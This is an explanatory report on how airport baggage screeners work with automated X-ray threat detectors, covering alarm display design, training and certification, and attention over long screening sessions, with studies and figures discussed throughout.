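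Lack of experience can't fully explain the larger effects, since the people who read the mammograms were professionals. Huegli and colleagues point out that the earlier images were black and white, and that colour makes prohibited items easier to find. The aid's target may matter more. The mammography aids looked for cancer and the students' aid looked for knives, so someone who had dismissed the mark could think the aid had found nothing else of the kind. Screeners know that an explosives detector doesn't look for knives, so its alarm gives them no reason to believe the rest of the bag is free of them.

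If this is right, miscues could do more harm with prohibited-item detectors than with explosives detectors. A detector that marks a hairdryer as a gun and misses the knife beside it resembles the students' aid. Automated decision would help with a hidden knife only if somebody opened the bag. A simpler measure would be to label each frame with the kind of threat suspected, to remind screeners who dismiss an explosives alarm to search for weapons. None of these experiments tested such labels.

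### False alarms that look like threats

A false alarm can mislead even when nothing else is hidden in the bag. Someone who sees a frame round a pair of socks will probably dismiss it, but a frame round a pen could make the pen look like a knife. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues tested the effect of this resemblance in a 2019 experiment, reported in *Some cues are more equal than others*. They asked 120 psychology students to find guns and knives in grey X-ray images while an aid marked suspect objects with a red frame. For half the students, the aid's false alarms marked objects that looked somewhat like weapons, such as part of a roller that resembled a gun, while for the other half they marked obviously different objects, such as a plastic box.

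Students did better when the false alarms were obvious. The first row of the table comes from the study. The estimates are calculated from the study's values for d′ and the criterion, again assuming a slope of 0.6 for d_a.

| | False alarms on similar objects | False alarms on dissimilar objects |
|---|---|---|
| d′ | 2.14 | 2.57 |
| Hit rate (estimate) | 90% | 87% |
| False-alarm rate (estimate) | 19% | 7% |
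| d_a (estimate) | 2.2 | 2.4 |

The paper's abstract gives the opposite result for performance, and its text is inconsistent about which group was readier to report a threat. The table uses the values from the results section, which fit the finding that students followed 79% of the alarms when the false ones looked plausible and 70% when they did not. The gap between the groups is about half as large with d_a as with d′, so part of the apparent loss in sensitivity may be a change in criterion. The larger number of needless searches matters to an airport whether it comes from lower sensitivity or a changed criterion.

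The similar objects were not very convincing. In a pilot study, 38 people rated how plausible each marked object was as a threat, from 0 to 1. The similar objects averaged 0.40, compared with 0.25 for the others. More convincing false alarms might have misled the students more often.

Chavaillaz and colleagues warn that a more capable detector could make people perform worse, because its remaining errors look more like real threats. But the experiment kept the number of false alarms the same in both groups, whereas a better detector would usually raise fewer. The study also varied reliability, and students performed better with the more reliable aid, though the improvement was small compared with the difference between the aids. One aid was right on 72% of the images (d′ 1.27) and the other on 91% (d′ 2.75). Students had a d′ of 2.23 with the first and 2.48 with the second, so with the better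 aid they performed slightly worse than the aid alone.

### Showing how sure the detector is

An ordinary alarm doesn't show whether the detector's score was just above the threshold or far above it. A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, shows some of this information by using several levels. In principle, a screener could then save most of their own judgement for the doubtful cases.

Zhou tested this in the simulated subway checkpoint with 18 students. The ordinary alarm displayed "Danger" or "Safe". The graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for images on which the aid was less certain. Both marked a suspected item with a red rectangle. Each student judged 100 images with each type of alarm, and 30 of each 100 contained a prohibited item. The table shows how often each message of the graded alarm was expected to appear with the least and the most accurate aid:

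| Message | Aid right 70% of the time | Aid right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | 13 images, 9 with a threat | 27 images, 24 with a threat |
| Warning | 29 images, 12 with a threat | 7 images, 3 with a threat |
| Possible safe | 35 images, 7 with a threat | 9 images, 2 with a threat |
| Safe | 23 images, 2 with a threat | 57 images, 1 with a threat |

With the 90% accurate aid, students had an average d′ of 1.87 when they used the graded alarm, and the same students reached about 2.8 with the ordinary alarm. The aid alone had a d′ of 2.56. The difference between the two alarms was significant at 90% accuracy (p = 0.003) but not at 70% or 80%.

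This is odd, because a student could have read "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe" and had the same advice as the ordinary alarm gives. Zhou suggests that when the aid is nearly always right, the extra messages add little and cause stress and confusion. But with the 90% aid, only 16 of 100 images had an uncertain message. A student who followed every "Danger" and "Safe" and did the opposite of every uncertain message would still have reached a d′ of about 2.2. So the students must also have gone against many of the "Danger" and "Safe" messages. Perhaps seeing some uncertain messages made them doubt the aid in general.

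These students may also have been unusual, as only six worked with the 90% aid. Zhou recruited 21 people and explains only one of the three exclusions. Each student used both alarms, which makes the result stronger than a comparison between two groups of six, but a larger experiment could easily give a different result. The advice to use graded alarms with less accurate detectors has even weaker support. At 70% accuracy, students rated the graded alarm highest for competence, faith and reliability, and said in interviews that they wanted more information, but neither the ratings nor their performance differed significantly between the alarms.

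In Bartlett and McCarley's experiment with coloured dots, people also used an aid inefficiently, whether or not it showed how strong its evidence was. Showing a confidence level therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make people weigh advice properly.

An airport could instead use the levels to decide what happens to a bag, though this has yet to be tested. Bags with a strong alarm would go straight to secondary screening, and screeners would judge bags with a weak alarm on screen. With the detector from the section on thresholds, which has a d′ of 1.9, a strong alarm set at a 5% false-alarm rate would mark 60% of bare explosives, and a weak alarm set at 20% would mark another 26%. If screeners acted on half of the weak true alarms, the checkpoint would catch 73% of the explosives, plus any that screeners found without an alarm. Screeners might well dismiss more than half, since a much larger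 proportion of weak alarms than strong ones would be false. European rules would also generally require a second screening for weak alarms, so the scheme fits better where the regulator allows screeners to clear them.

### Before or after the screener's own judgement

An alarm that appears with the image can guide the search. An alarm that appears only after the screener's first decision can't guide that search, but it also can't stop the screener from searching the rest of the bag. For example, a frame around some cheese would not make a screener miss a knife they had already found. The screener also could not treat the absence of an alarm as a reason to look less carefully, because they would not yet know whether there was one.

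The baggage experiments give no direct evidence on whether this works. Rieger and colleagues showed the aid's verdict at the start of each trial, Zhou displayed it on the same screen as the image, and Huegli and colleagues included the frames in the image from the beginning. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, the timing of the advice varied between experiments but performance changed little, which gives no reason to expect a large gain from timing alone.

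In the chocolate experiments, knowing the verdict beforehand sped up decisions about moulds that the software had correctly classified as intact. These moulds looked the same in both halves of each experiment, because no box appeared, yet people decided 0.2 to 0.3 seconds faster in the half in which the software could draw boxes. Müller and colleagues suggest that the absence of a box reassured them. People did not miss significantly more of the faults that the software had failed to mark, though error rates rose slightly in both experiments. Hiding the verdict until after the first decision would remove this reassurance and the time it saves.

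A second look may not take long. Suppose a screener wrongly rejects 7% of harmless bags and the detector wrongly alarms on 9%. If their errors are independent, they disagree on about 15% of harmless bags. If the display prompted a five-second recheck only when they disagreed, it would add less than a second per bag on average, compared with the 18 seconds available for each bag in a lane that handles 200 an hour.

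The greater drawback is that the screener has to search every bag without help first. In the second chocolate experiment, that help saved more than a second per image. Screeners could also undo the benefit of delaying the alarm. They might search carelessly because they know the detector will check afterwards, or they might stick to their first decision and dismiss a correct alarm. An airport could test this with planted threats by showing alarms to some screeners immediately and to others only after a first decision. It would need to compare the final hit rates, because independent first decisions are of no use if screeners then ignore the detector.

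### Explaining an alarm

A frame shows where the suspected threat is, but not why the software flagged it. A screener may see an ordinary laptop in the frame and not know what triggered the detector. More detailed explanations often use a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the software. Müller and colleagues chose frames partly because a heat map can cover the target.

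Explanations can also be wrong when the verdict is right. Developers usually generate a heat map by applying a separate method to a finished classifier, and different methods can highlight very different parts of the image for the same classifier. If the software correctly recognises that a bag contains a knife but the heat map highlights the hairdryer, it creates a miscue that a plain warning would have avoided. Prohibited-item detectors that locate objects as part of their analysis have less need for such a method, but they can still mark the wrong object.

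Designers can also explain the detector's weaknesses in advance. In the experiment with plausible and implausible false alarms, Chavaillaz and colleagues told half of the students that the aid might mistake a harmless object for a threat because the two looked alike. The explanation did not improve detection. When a threat was present, students who received the explanation took 1.59 seconds to respond, while the others took 1.37 seconds. The explanation also slowed responses to harmless images by about a second among students with the less reliable aid. Its only benefit was lower perceived workload in the group that had both the less reliable aid and the implausible false alarms.

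The explanation did not include the aid's accuracy, which the students underestimated. On average, they thought the 91% aid was right about 71% of the time and the 72% aid about 62% of the time. People probably remember a detector's mistakes better than its successes. Displaying measured hit rates and false-alarm rates would correct the estimate but might not change behaviour. Screeners in the 2022 experiment with electronic devices knew both rates and still dismissed about half the true alarms.

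### Letting screeners switch the aid off

In a 2018 experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues, participants who could choose their level of support did not show the expected benefits. They set the level they preferred instead of adapting the aid to each bag. The case for giving screeners a switch is that people know when they need help, so a screener could search an easy bag without a frame distracting from the rest of the image and turn on the aid for a difficult one.

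The later comparison of screeners and students used a similar switch, which let participants change the level of support at any time while an image was on the screen. The first image appeared without support, and each later image started at the level the participant had last used. Chavaillaz and colleagues found that screeners and students used the levels in much the same way and changed them about equally often. The three screeners who never turned the aid on may have decided against it, or may simply have kept the initial setting.

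If operators treat a switch as a lasting preference, its starting position matters, so an airport that wants screeners to use a detector should have it on at the start of every bag. Screeners should still be able to hide a frame briefly, because it may cover part of an object or draw attention away from the surrounding area. A key that hides the frame only while held down would allow this without switching off the detector for the rest of the shift. Hiding the frame should not cancel the alarm, particularly where the rules require secondary screening whatever the screener thinks.

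### Flat and three-dimensional images

These experiments used flat images, some with a second view from another angle, while the newest detectors work with CT scanners. In a flat image, a frame around a laptop also surrounds anything under it, so the screener can't tell which object set off the alarm. In a CT image, a three-dimensional mark can follow a single object, but it may be out of sight until the screener turns the image, so the display needs another sign of the alarm.

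3D images seem to help screeners even without an alarm. *Detecting bombs in hold baggage* (2025) by Latscha and colleagues concludes that screeners detect bombs better with 3D than with 2D imaging when image quality is the same. That condition matters to a buyer because CT images have often been less sharp than flat ones, and a blurred detonator is hard to recognise from any angle. The finding also does not show how much a detector adds to a 3D image. If screeners already find more bombs in 3D images unaided, marking them may bring a smaller gain than it did in the experiments with flat images. A miscue might do less harm if screeners routinely rotate the bag and so see more of it, or more harm if they stop rotating it once they can see the marked object. An airport that buys CT scanners and a detector together should therefore test its screeners on 3D images both with and without alarms.

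## Training and certifying screeners to work with a detector

A screener who works with a detector has to know what threats look like in X-ray images, what mistakes the detector makes, and what to do when it raises an alarm and when it doesn't. Researchers have tested threat-recognition training on hundreds of screeners, but there is much less evidence on how to teach screeners about detectors.

### What makes a threat hard to see

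Viewpoint affects how easily screeners recognise an object. A folding knife is easy to recognise when it lies flat but much harder when it is scanned edge-on and appears as a thin line. A laptop lying on top of the knife also makes it harder to recognise because the two shadows merge, which researchers call superposition. So do clutter from small objects and areas of the bag so dense that X-rays hardly get through.

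Bolfing, Halbherr and Schwaninger (2008), in *How Image Based Factors and Human Factors Contribute to Threat Detection Performance*, turned these factors into measurements. They measured clutter by the amount of fine detail in the image, and the density of a bag by its opacity:

opacity = number of pixels darker than a set value / number of pixels in the bag

The measure of superposition compared images of a bag with and without the threat, pixel by pixel. The less the two images differ, the better the bag's contents hide the threat. The estimate of viewpoint's effect was the average difficulty that screeners had with the same object at the same angle in other images.

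*The Impact of Image Based Factors and Training on Threat Detection Performance* (2008), by Schwaninger, Bolfing and colleagues, reports the largest test of these factors, with 200 screeners at five European sites. The researchers placed each of 64 threats in 16 bags, covering every combination of easy or difficult angle, low or high superposition, simple or complex bag, and small or large bag. Screeners also saw the same bags without a threat, so the test had 2,048 images. The table shows the size of each factor's correlation with d′, regardless of direction, from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect one).

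| Factor | Correlation with d′ |
|---|---|
| View difficulty | 0.70 |
| Hours of computer-based training | 0.63 |
| Superposition | 0.58 |
| Opacity | 0.22 |
| Bag size | 0.07 |
| Clutter | 0.05 |

The table isn't a ranking of what an airport should work on, because training hours explain differences between screeners and the other factors explain differences between images. View difficulty also has an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers calculated it from screeners' performance and it includes differences between types of threat. Clutter may matter more than its correlation suggests, since bag complexity had a large effect in a second analysis that combined clutter and opacity into one measure.

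Schwaninger and colleagues also analysed 16,329 stored threat images that about 700 screeners had seen during normal work at a large European airport. View difficulty again had the largest effect, followed by superposition, while clutter and bag size had no significant effect. All the effects were small by the usual statistical conventions, and the software had probably failed to insert threats into some kinds of bag more often than others.

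Objects seen at unusual angles or partly hidden by others can be hard to recognise even when a detector frames them. A knife seen edge-on, for example, is only a thin line inside the frame, and a screener who is allowed to clear alarms has to decide what that line is. Training should include framed objects like these, because screeners are most likely to dismiss true alarms on objects they can't recognise.

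### Adaptive computer-based training

In computer-based training, a screener looks at an image of a bag, clicks on any threat and decides whether the bag may pass. The program then shows whether the decision was right and highlights any threat. An adaptive program adjusts the difficulty to each trainee. It starts with threats shown from an easy angle, barely covered by other objects, in simple bags. Once the trainee recognises a threat reliably, the program rotates it further, then covers more of it with other objects, and finally places it in more complex bags.

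Researchers compared an adaptive training program with two conventional ones at two European airports, where 372 screeners trained for about 20 minutes a week over six months. After three months, those using the adaptive program were about one standard deviation better than their colleagues, a large difference. At one airport, the conventional program produced no improvement. Screeners found bombs hard to detect at first, but after six months of adaptive training they detected bombs as well as guns. Knives improved least. Screeners also got better at recognising threats that were not in the program but were shaped like ones that were. A later study, financed by the Canadian authority CATSA, found strong improvements for all types of threat.

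The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from adapting the difficulty, because the adaptive program also had more threats, seen from more angles, and its users took the test in an interface they already knew. It is also unclear how far the learning extends to weapons that look different from those in the program. Hardmeier, Jaeger and colleagues concluded in a 2010 paper listed by CASRA that the benefit of training for detecting bombs depends heavily on the types of bombs used in it.

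More training seems to help, but with diminishing returns. In the study by Bolfing and colleagues, sensitivity rose with the logarithm of training hours, so going from 10 to 20 hours improved it about as much as going from 50 to 100. Training and age together explained 69% of the differences between the 90 screeners. Older screeners did slightly better on average, but only because they had trained more. Among screeners with equal training, the older ones did worse. Training hours weren't assigned at random, though, and motivated or talented screeners may have chosen to train more, so the effect of training may be smaller than it looks.

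Commercial interests are another reason for caution. Adrian Schwaninger co-authored all of these studies, and CASRA, which he chairs, supplies a later version of the adaptive program. According to CASRA's *News & Newsletter*, Peru's civil aviation authority has selected it.

Training and detectors probably help with different parts of the job. An analysis of screening times at a European airport found that training had a particularly strong effect on the non-search part of the task, which includes recognising an object and deciding what to do. A detector's frame mainly helps with the search. A screener who is allowed to clear alarms therefore needs training at least as much as one who works without a detector.

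Training improved the detection of knives least, so a prohibited-item detector may help more with knives than with guns. The bombs in the six-month comparison all had a detonator, wires and a power source, so its results are no reason to expect similar gains with bare explosives. For these, an airport has to depend mainly on the explosives detector and on what happens after it alarms.

Training programs also leave out part of the job. Researchers at the Queensland University of Technology used eye tracking to observe 39 screeners at an Australian airport (QUT, 2024). When screeners were unsure, they changed how the image looked and asked colleagues for help. Beginners left more decisions to other staff and took about six months on the job to solve such problems the way experienced screeners do. Beginners who are used to handing difficult decisions to colleagues might also hand them to a detector,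 although the study did not examine this.

### Virtual reality for 3D images

Screeners who use CT scanners have to learn what a threat looks like as they rotate its image. Wyssenbach, Kaufmann and Schwaninger (2025), in *3D Object Training Beyond the 2D Screen*, tested a program in which trainees handle a realistic virtual weapon while its CT image turns with it on a screen behind. They divided fifty psychology students into a group that used the program with a mouse and an ordinary monitor, a group that used it with a virtual-reality headset, and a group that had no training. The two trained groups had six 20-minute sessions over two weeks. Everyone took the same test before and after, with 200 CT images, 40 of which contained a threat. The test threats were similar to the training threats but were different objects.

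| Before and after training | Monitor | Headset | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 69% → 78% | 65% → 75% | 65% → 66% |
| False-alarm rate | 16% → 11% | 18% → 8% | 18% → 12% |
| d_a (slope 0.5) | 1.29 → 1.78 | 1.12 → 1.79 | 1.10 → 1.34 |
| Time per harmless image | 19.6 → 16.6 s | 19.7 → 14.9 s | 19.9 → 13.5 s |

The untrained students also improved, which shows how much people gain from taking the test a second time. Both trained groups improved significantly more in d_a than the untrained students. They also spent longer on harmless images in the second test, so part of their advantage may come from searching more patiently.

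The headset's advantage over the monitor is uncertain. It was barely significant with d′ (p = 0.048) and not significant with d_a (p = 0.10), the measure that suits X-ray tasks better. Students enjoyed the headset more, though their enjoyment of both versions fell after the first sessions, and one student felt unwell while wearing it. The experiment doesn't show that either version is better than ordinary computer-based training, because the comparison group had no training. The threats were guns, gun parts, knives and items such as pepper spray, so the results don't cover bombs.

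A larger experiment with 162 working screeners gives less reason to buy headsets. Wyssenbach, Kaufmann and Schwaninger (2025), in *Segmentation influences learning*, taught them about CT scanners and checkpoint procedures, either in virtual reality or with an ordinary video. Interest and enjoyment did not differ significantly between the two. Screeners learned more when the lesson ran without interruption than when they started each segment themselves, although earlier research on multimedia lessons suggests the opposite. The test covered only knowledge, so the results don't show whether headsets help people recognise threats.

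### Teaching how the detector fails

Screeners need to know when the detector is likely to miss a knife, as well as what a knife looks like. For this they need what psychologists call a mental model, an idea of how the detector works that lets them predict and explain its behaviour. A screener with a good mental model would expect a prohibited-item detector to have trouble with an unusual weapon and an explosives detector to alarm on cheese.

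Explaining the detector to screeners is the obvious way to help them build a mental model of it. In *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening*, Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi (2025) randomly assigned 33 screeners to receive either basic or detailed information about a prohibited-item detector. The screeners then took a knowledge test, tried to explain the detector's correct and incorrect suggestions on X-ray images, and completed a trust questionnaire.

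Screeners with the detailed information knew more facts, but they did not explain the detector's suggestions measurably better or report more trust in it. The experiment had only about 16 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation and could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The unchanged trust is not necessarily a failure, because an honest explanation of a detector's weaknesses should reduce trust that is too high. In the group with detailed information, people who like working with technology trusted the detector more than those who don't, so the same lesson may raise some screeners' trust and lower that of others.

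Other experiments also suggest that teaching people facts alone does little. In the 2019 experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues, students who learned why the aid confused harmless objects with weapons did not detect more threats. Staufer and colleagues suggest discussing examples of the detector's decisions or letting screeners practise with it, which has shown promising early results with other AI systems.

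Trainers can include planned detector failures in practice. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people in a simulated process-control task where an aid diagnosed faults. Participants who had experienced failures of the aid during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not always completely.

The kind of failure screeners experience in training seems to matter. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) trained 45 people on a simulated plant with a system that repaired faults automatically. For some trainees it always worked, for others it diagnosed faults wrongly, and for the rest it missed them. A week later, everyone encountered both wrong diagnoses and misses. Those who had trained with misses were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, and the differences in trust between the groups disappeared during the test. If this carries over to baggage, a screener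 who has practised only with missed threats may still be misled when the detector puts a frame in the wrong place.

These experiments had few participants, none of whom were searching bags. Practice with an imperfect detector also doesn't guarantee good decisions. In Huegli and colleagues' experiment with electronic devices, screeners dismissed about half of the true alarms even after practising with feedback. The practice was short and had no exercises specifically on alarms that screeners tend to dismiss. Screeners may even have learned from it that most alarms were false.

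Training with failures could therefore do harm as well as good. Trainees who see repeated false alarms may learn to distrust every frame, while those who see mostly true alarms may learn to follow the frame without thinking. Feedback should show what the detector reacted to and where the threat was, so that trainees learn which alarms deserve a closer look. It should include true alarms on objects that look harmless, such as a bare explosive that resembles food. Trainees who see only obvious bombs in the frames may conclude that they can clear an alarm whenever the object looks harmless.

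### What to do with an alarm, or without one

Screeners need to know which alarms they may clear, as well as how the detector works. In Europe, the rules generally let them clear alarms from a prohibited-item detector but not from an explosives detector. Clearing an explosives alarm because the marked object looks like cheese would therefore be a mistake, even if the screener is right about the object. In a lane with both detectors, trainees should practise telling the two kinds of alarm apart until they can do it without thinking.

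After any alarm, the screener should also search the rest of the image. CASRA (2025) recommends teaching this for explosives alarms because of the miscue experiment described in the section on display design, although that experiment did not test whether the instruction helps. Screeners may agree with the instruction and still stop early when they are busy. Trainers can give them a reason to follow it by including marked bags in which the real threat lies outside the frame and counting the answer as correct only if the trainee clicks on the threat.

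When the detector does not raise an alarm, screeners should search the bag as carefully as they would without a detector. This is hard to teach because, at work, an unmarked bag almost never contains a threat. The instruction does not apply under alarm-only viewing, where screeners never see unmarked bags and need much more practice with false alarms.

If every alarmed bag goes to secondary screening, training for the people who search those bags also matters more. CASRA notes that training has traditionally concentrated on interpreting images and neglected secondary screening. Since 2023, CASRA and the Swiss aviation authority have been studying how automation changes what security staff need to learn, and CASRA plans to develop and evaluate new training. Someone who opens a bag because of an explosives alarm should know where the detector's frame was on the image and should still search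 the rest of the bag for knives.

### Selecting and certifying screeners

Not everyone becomes a good screener with practice. Schwaninger describes a screener who detected threats seen from the front but did much worse when they were rotated. Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger (2006), in *Increased Detection Performance in Airport Security Screening Using the X-Ray ORT*, argue that training can only partly improve how well screeners cope with rotated threats, overlapping objects and complex bags. They therefore propose testing applicants before hiring. Half of the 256 images in the X-Ray Object Recognition Test (ORT) contain a gun or a knife, shown from the front or rotated, and hidden to different degrees. Schwaninger and colleagues report that selecting applicants with such tests can substantially improve detection.

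The test measures visual ability, not how someone responds to advice. Among applicants who do equally well, some may follow every frame and others may ignore them. An airport could add a short block of images with frames to find out, but should not reject applicants based on the result until research shows that it predicts performance at work. CASRA is also investigating whether screeners need different visual abilities for 3D images.

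In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* requires people who operate X-ray equipment to pass a standardised image interpretation test before certification and to recertify at least every three years. Between certifications, they need at least six hours of image recognition training and testing every six months, unless they get enough practice from threat images projected during work. That minimum is about 14 minutes a week, less than the 20 minutes in the comparison of adaptive and conventional programs.

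The regulation does not prescribe one common European test. The UK Department for Transport commissioned a national test in 2003, according to *National X-Ray Competency Test* by QinetiQ, a defence and technology company. QinetiQ has since developed versions for cabin baggage, hold baggage, and cargo and mail. US federal law requires 40 hours of classroom instruction or an equivalent programme, 60 hours of on-the-job instruction and an annual proficiency review.

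### Does a test without the detector still measure the job?

A certification test should be reliable, valid and standardised, according to Steiner-Koller, Bolfing and Schwaninger (2009) in *Assessment of X-ray image interpretation competency of aviation security screeners*. A reliable test gives the same person similar scores on different occasions, a standardised test is the same for everybody, and a valid test measures what it is supposed to measure. A test without the detector may accurately measure how well screeners work unaided, but this is no longer a valid measure of their job once they work with a detector.

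Suppose that three screeners each find 60% of the bombs in a test without a detector. They then work with a detector that marks 75% of the bombs:

| | Marked bombs reported | Unmarked bombs found | All bombs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Ben | 55% | 40% | 51% |
| Carla | 100% | 20% | 80% |

Anna, Ben and Carla score the same on the test without the detector, although Ben finds far fewer bombs than the others when he works with one. A single score with the detector would also be misleading, because Anna and Carla would look equally good even though Carla follows the detector and hardly searches for herself. If an attacker brings a new kind of bomb that the detector does not recognise, Anna will find it about half the time and Carla one time in five.

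How much this matters depends on the protocol. If every bag with an alarm goes to secondary screening, all three screeners send on 75% of the bombs because of the alarms alone. Adding the unmarked bombs they find brings Anna to 88%, Ben to 85% and Carla to 80%. They then differ mainly in how well they search unmarked bags, and a test without a detector is a better guide to that, provided they search just as hard when a detector is present. If screeners may clear alarms, the test also has to measure how they judge them.

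Airports should keep the existing test without the detector and add a part with it. Screeners need to be able to find threats themselves when the detector fails or misses something. Results from the existing test also remain comparable when an airport changes its threshold or buys another detector, whereas a test with alarms applies only to a similar detector. CASRA has been studying how new screening technology affects certification, but what a test with the detector should contain is still an open question.

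### A sample training sequence

The sequence below combines these findings for a lane where screeners may clear some alarms. The last column shows what researchers have tested and what is inference.

| Stage | What the trainee does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Practice without the detector | Learns to recognise threats, at increasing difficulty | Tested with screeners. Large gains, but not equally for all threats |
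| 2. Facts about the detector | Learns what it looks for, how often it is wrong and which alarms the screener may clear | Tested with 33 screeners. More knowledge, no measurable gain in understanding |
| 3. Practice with true and false alarms | Judges marked objects and then sees what each one was | Inference. Short practice did not stop screeners from dismissing true alarms |
| 4. Practice with misses and miscues | Searches unmarked bags, and the rest of the image in marked ones | Failures in training made people check more in a process-control task. Untested for baggage |
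| 5. Practice at a realistic error rate | Works with the detector as it behaves in the lane | Inference |
| 6. Test with separate scores | Responds to each kind of case without feedback | Inference |

Starting training without the detector ensures that the trainee can recognise a threat before seeing frames around it. It also provides a baseline score. No experiment has tested whether this order is better than introducing the detector from the start.

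Stages 3 and 4 need many more detector failures than a screener would see at work, because otherwise practice would take far too long. The trainer should tell screeners this, and stage 5 should correct the impression that the detector is usually wrong. Stage 5 can use the detector's real hit rate and false-alarm rate, but it can't use the real threat rate, because at one threat per million bags a session would contain none. The trainer should explain that threats are much rarer at the checkpoint.

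The test could have 300 images:

| Case | Images | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Threat inside the frame | 30 | Report it |
| Threat without an alarm | 30 | Find and report it |
| Threat outside the frame | 30 | Find and report it |
| Harmless bag with an alarm | 60 | Clear it if the rules allow, otherwise send it on |
| Harmless bag without an alarm | 150 | Let it pass |

Trainees should click on the threat whenever they report one, so that they aren't credited with finding the knife when they send on a miscued bag only because of the frame. For explosives alarms that a screener may not clear, the test should score separately whether the trainee sent the bag on and whether they found any other threat in it. With 15 seconds per image, the test would take at most 75 minutes, and an airport could divide it into four sessions.

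Thirty images of each kind are enough to identify serious weaknesses but not to rank screeners. A screener who on average finds half of the unmarked threats could easily score anywhere between a third and two-thirds on one test. The airport could require a minimum score for each case and retest those who fall just short. It should not average the scores, because a high score on marked threats would then hide a low one on threats that the detector missed. It should also use the score for each case to choose what the screener practises next. Someone who clears true alarms needs more practice with marked objects, and someone who misses unmarked knives should go back to practising without a detector.

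## Scheduling the work to keep attention

A screener who passes every test can still miss a knife at work, possibly because the screener has been looking at images for too long, or because knives are so rare that the screener hardly expects to see one. The two causes are easy to confuse because both lower the hit rate, but they need different remedies. Tiredness and boredom build up during a session, so a break may help. Shorter sessions do not reduce the effect of rarity, which is present even when a screener has just sat down.

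### Watching for too long

The psychologist Norman Mackworth published the classic experiments on attention over time in 1948. People watched a pointer move round a dial in small steps and had to report its occasional larger jumps. They missed more and more of these jumps during the first half-hour, though short breaks restored their performance. Later studies often found this decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, after about 15 minutes, and sooner in difficult tasks. As it sets in, people typically detect fewer signals, raise more false alarms and respond more slowly, so they seem to lose sensitivity.

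Buser's thesis compares two common explanations for why performance falls over time. According to resource theory, paying attention uses up a limited supply of mental resources, so performance should fall faster when there is more to do. According to underload theory, monotony makes attention drift, so performance should fall faster when little happens.

Someone watching a dial can miss the pointer's jump by looking away for a moment, but an X-ray image stays on the screen for several seconds and the screener has to give an answer for every bag, so a brief lapse may only delay the answer. Performance also changes differently over a long session. In a 2007 laboratory study by Ghylin and colleagues, professional screeners worked through four one-hour blocks. After the first hour they found fewer threats, but they also raised fewer false alarms and answered faster, and their sensitivity did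 not fall. Rubinstein proposed in 2020 that people who inspect images for a long time save effort by working faster and reporting fewer threats.

### Expecting nothing

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images in a laboratory missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. Careless key presses can't fully explain it. In a 2009 experiment by Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe, people searching realistic bags for guns and knives still missed more threats when threats were rare, even though they could take back an answer.

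Professional screeners are also more likely to miss a threat when threats are rare. Wolfe and colleagues later tested newly trained American screeners, who detected a larger share of the threats when half of the bags contained one than when 5% or fewer did. The screeners received feedback only in the high-prevalence part, which may have contributed to the difference. They kept some of the gain when threats became rare again, so a few minutes of practice with many threats before a session might help. Nobody knows how long the benefit would last at a checkpoint.

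When threats are rare, screeners can miss more of them in two ways. They may shift their criterion and take a knife for a pen, because almost everything that looks like this is harmless, or they may end the search before looking at the knife. Wolfe and colleagues attribute the extra misses mainly to the criterion, because false alarms also become rarer and sensitivity stays about the same. In the example in the first section, a screener who became strict enough to cut false alarms from 20% to 2% would miss 37% of the threats instead of 15%, with no loss of ability.

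People also answer faster when threats are rare, which suggests that they search less. Searching less lowers both hits and false alarms, because people look at fewer threats and fewer objects they could mistake for one. Being less willing to report a threat also lowers both, so hit and false-alarm rates can't show how many misses come from each cause. Separating the two would take eye tracking, to see whether people looked at the threats they missed.

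Screeners stop many bags for bottles of water but hardly ever see a bomb, and finding bottles often may not do much to keep them ready for a bomb. In experiments with X-ray images, Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2010), in *Relative Prevalence*, found that people did worse when they had to look for two kinds of target, and worse still when one kind was rarer than the other. Airports raise the prevalence of serious threats by planting stored images of them.

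### The 20-minute rule

European rules limit continuous inspection of X-ray images at checkpoints to 20 minutes, according to *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023). Screeners then take a ten-minute break or move to another position, such as helping passengers unpack or searching bags by hand. Buser and colleagues believe the limit comes from vigilance research and not from studies of baggage screening, but their only source for this is a conversation with an airport security expert.

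The rule wastes time at airports with remote rooms, because screeners have to walk to and from the checkpoint. If each change takes two minutes, an airport loses about 9% of the working time with 20-minute sessions and 5% with 40-minute sessions. Remote rooms were not exempt when Buser and colleagues ran their field study, so the researchers needed permission from the national aviation authorities for longer sessions. They also had to monitor detection and stop at once if security was at risk. The European Commission amends the regulation often, so an airport should check the current consolidated text before it plans longer sessions.

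### An hour in the simulator

Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, tested longer sessions in a simulated task before anyone tried them with real passengers. Seventy-one professional screeners inspected images for an hour on two occasions, a few weeks apart. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked straight through. Half of the images contained a gun, a knife or a bomb on one occasion, and one in eight did on the other. The test switched to a new set of images every five minutes, and only the first 24 images of each set counted, so fast and slow screeners were scored on the same images.

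Sensitivity (d_a) did not fall in either group. It rose slightly after the first 20 minutes, perhaps because screeners spent that time warming up or getting used to the test. Breaks made no measurable difference to hits, false alarms or sensitivity, but screeners without breaks reported more distress, which might affect their performance in the long run.

The screeners' criterion for rejecting a bag did change, and the direction depended on how common threats were. When half of the images contained a threat, screeners became more willing to reject bags after the first 20 minutes and false alarms rose, but when only one in eight did, they became less willing and false alarms fell. The researchers had told them how common threats would be, but they apparently had to experience it before they adjusted. They must have been responding to the prevalence, because the same people shifted in opposite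 directions in the two conditions. Someone who looked only at the sessions with fewer threats might have blamed fatigue for the drop in rejections.

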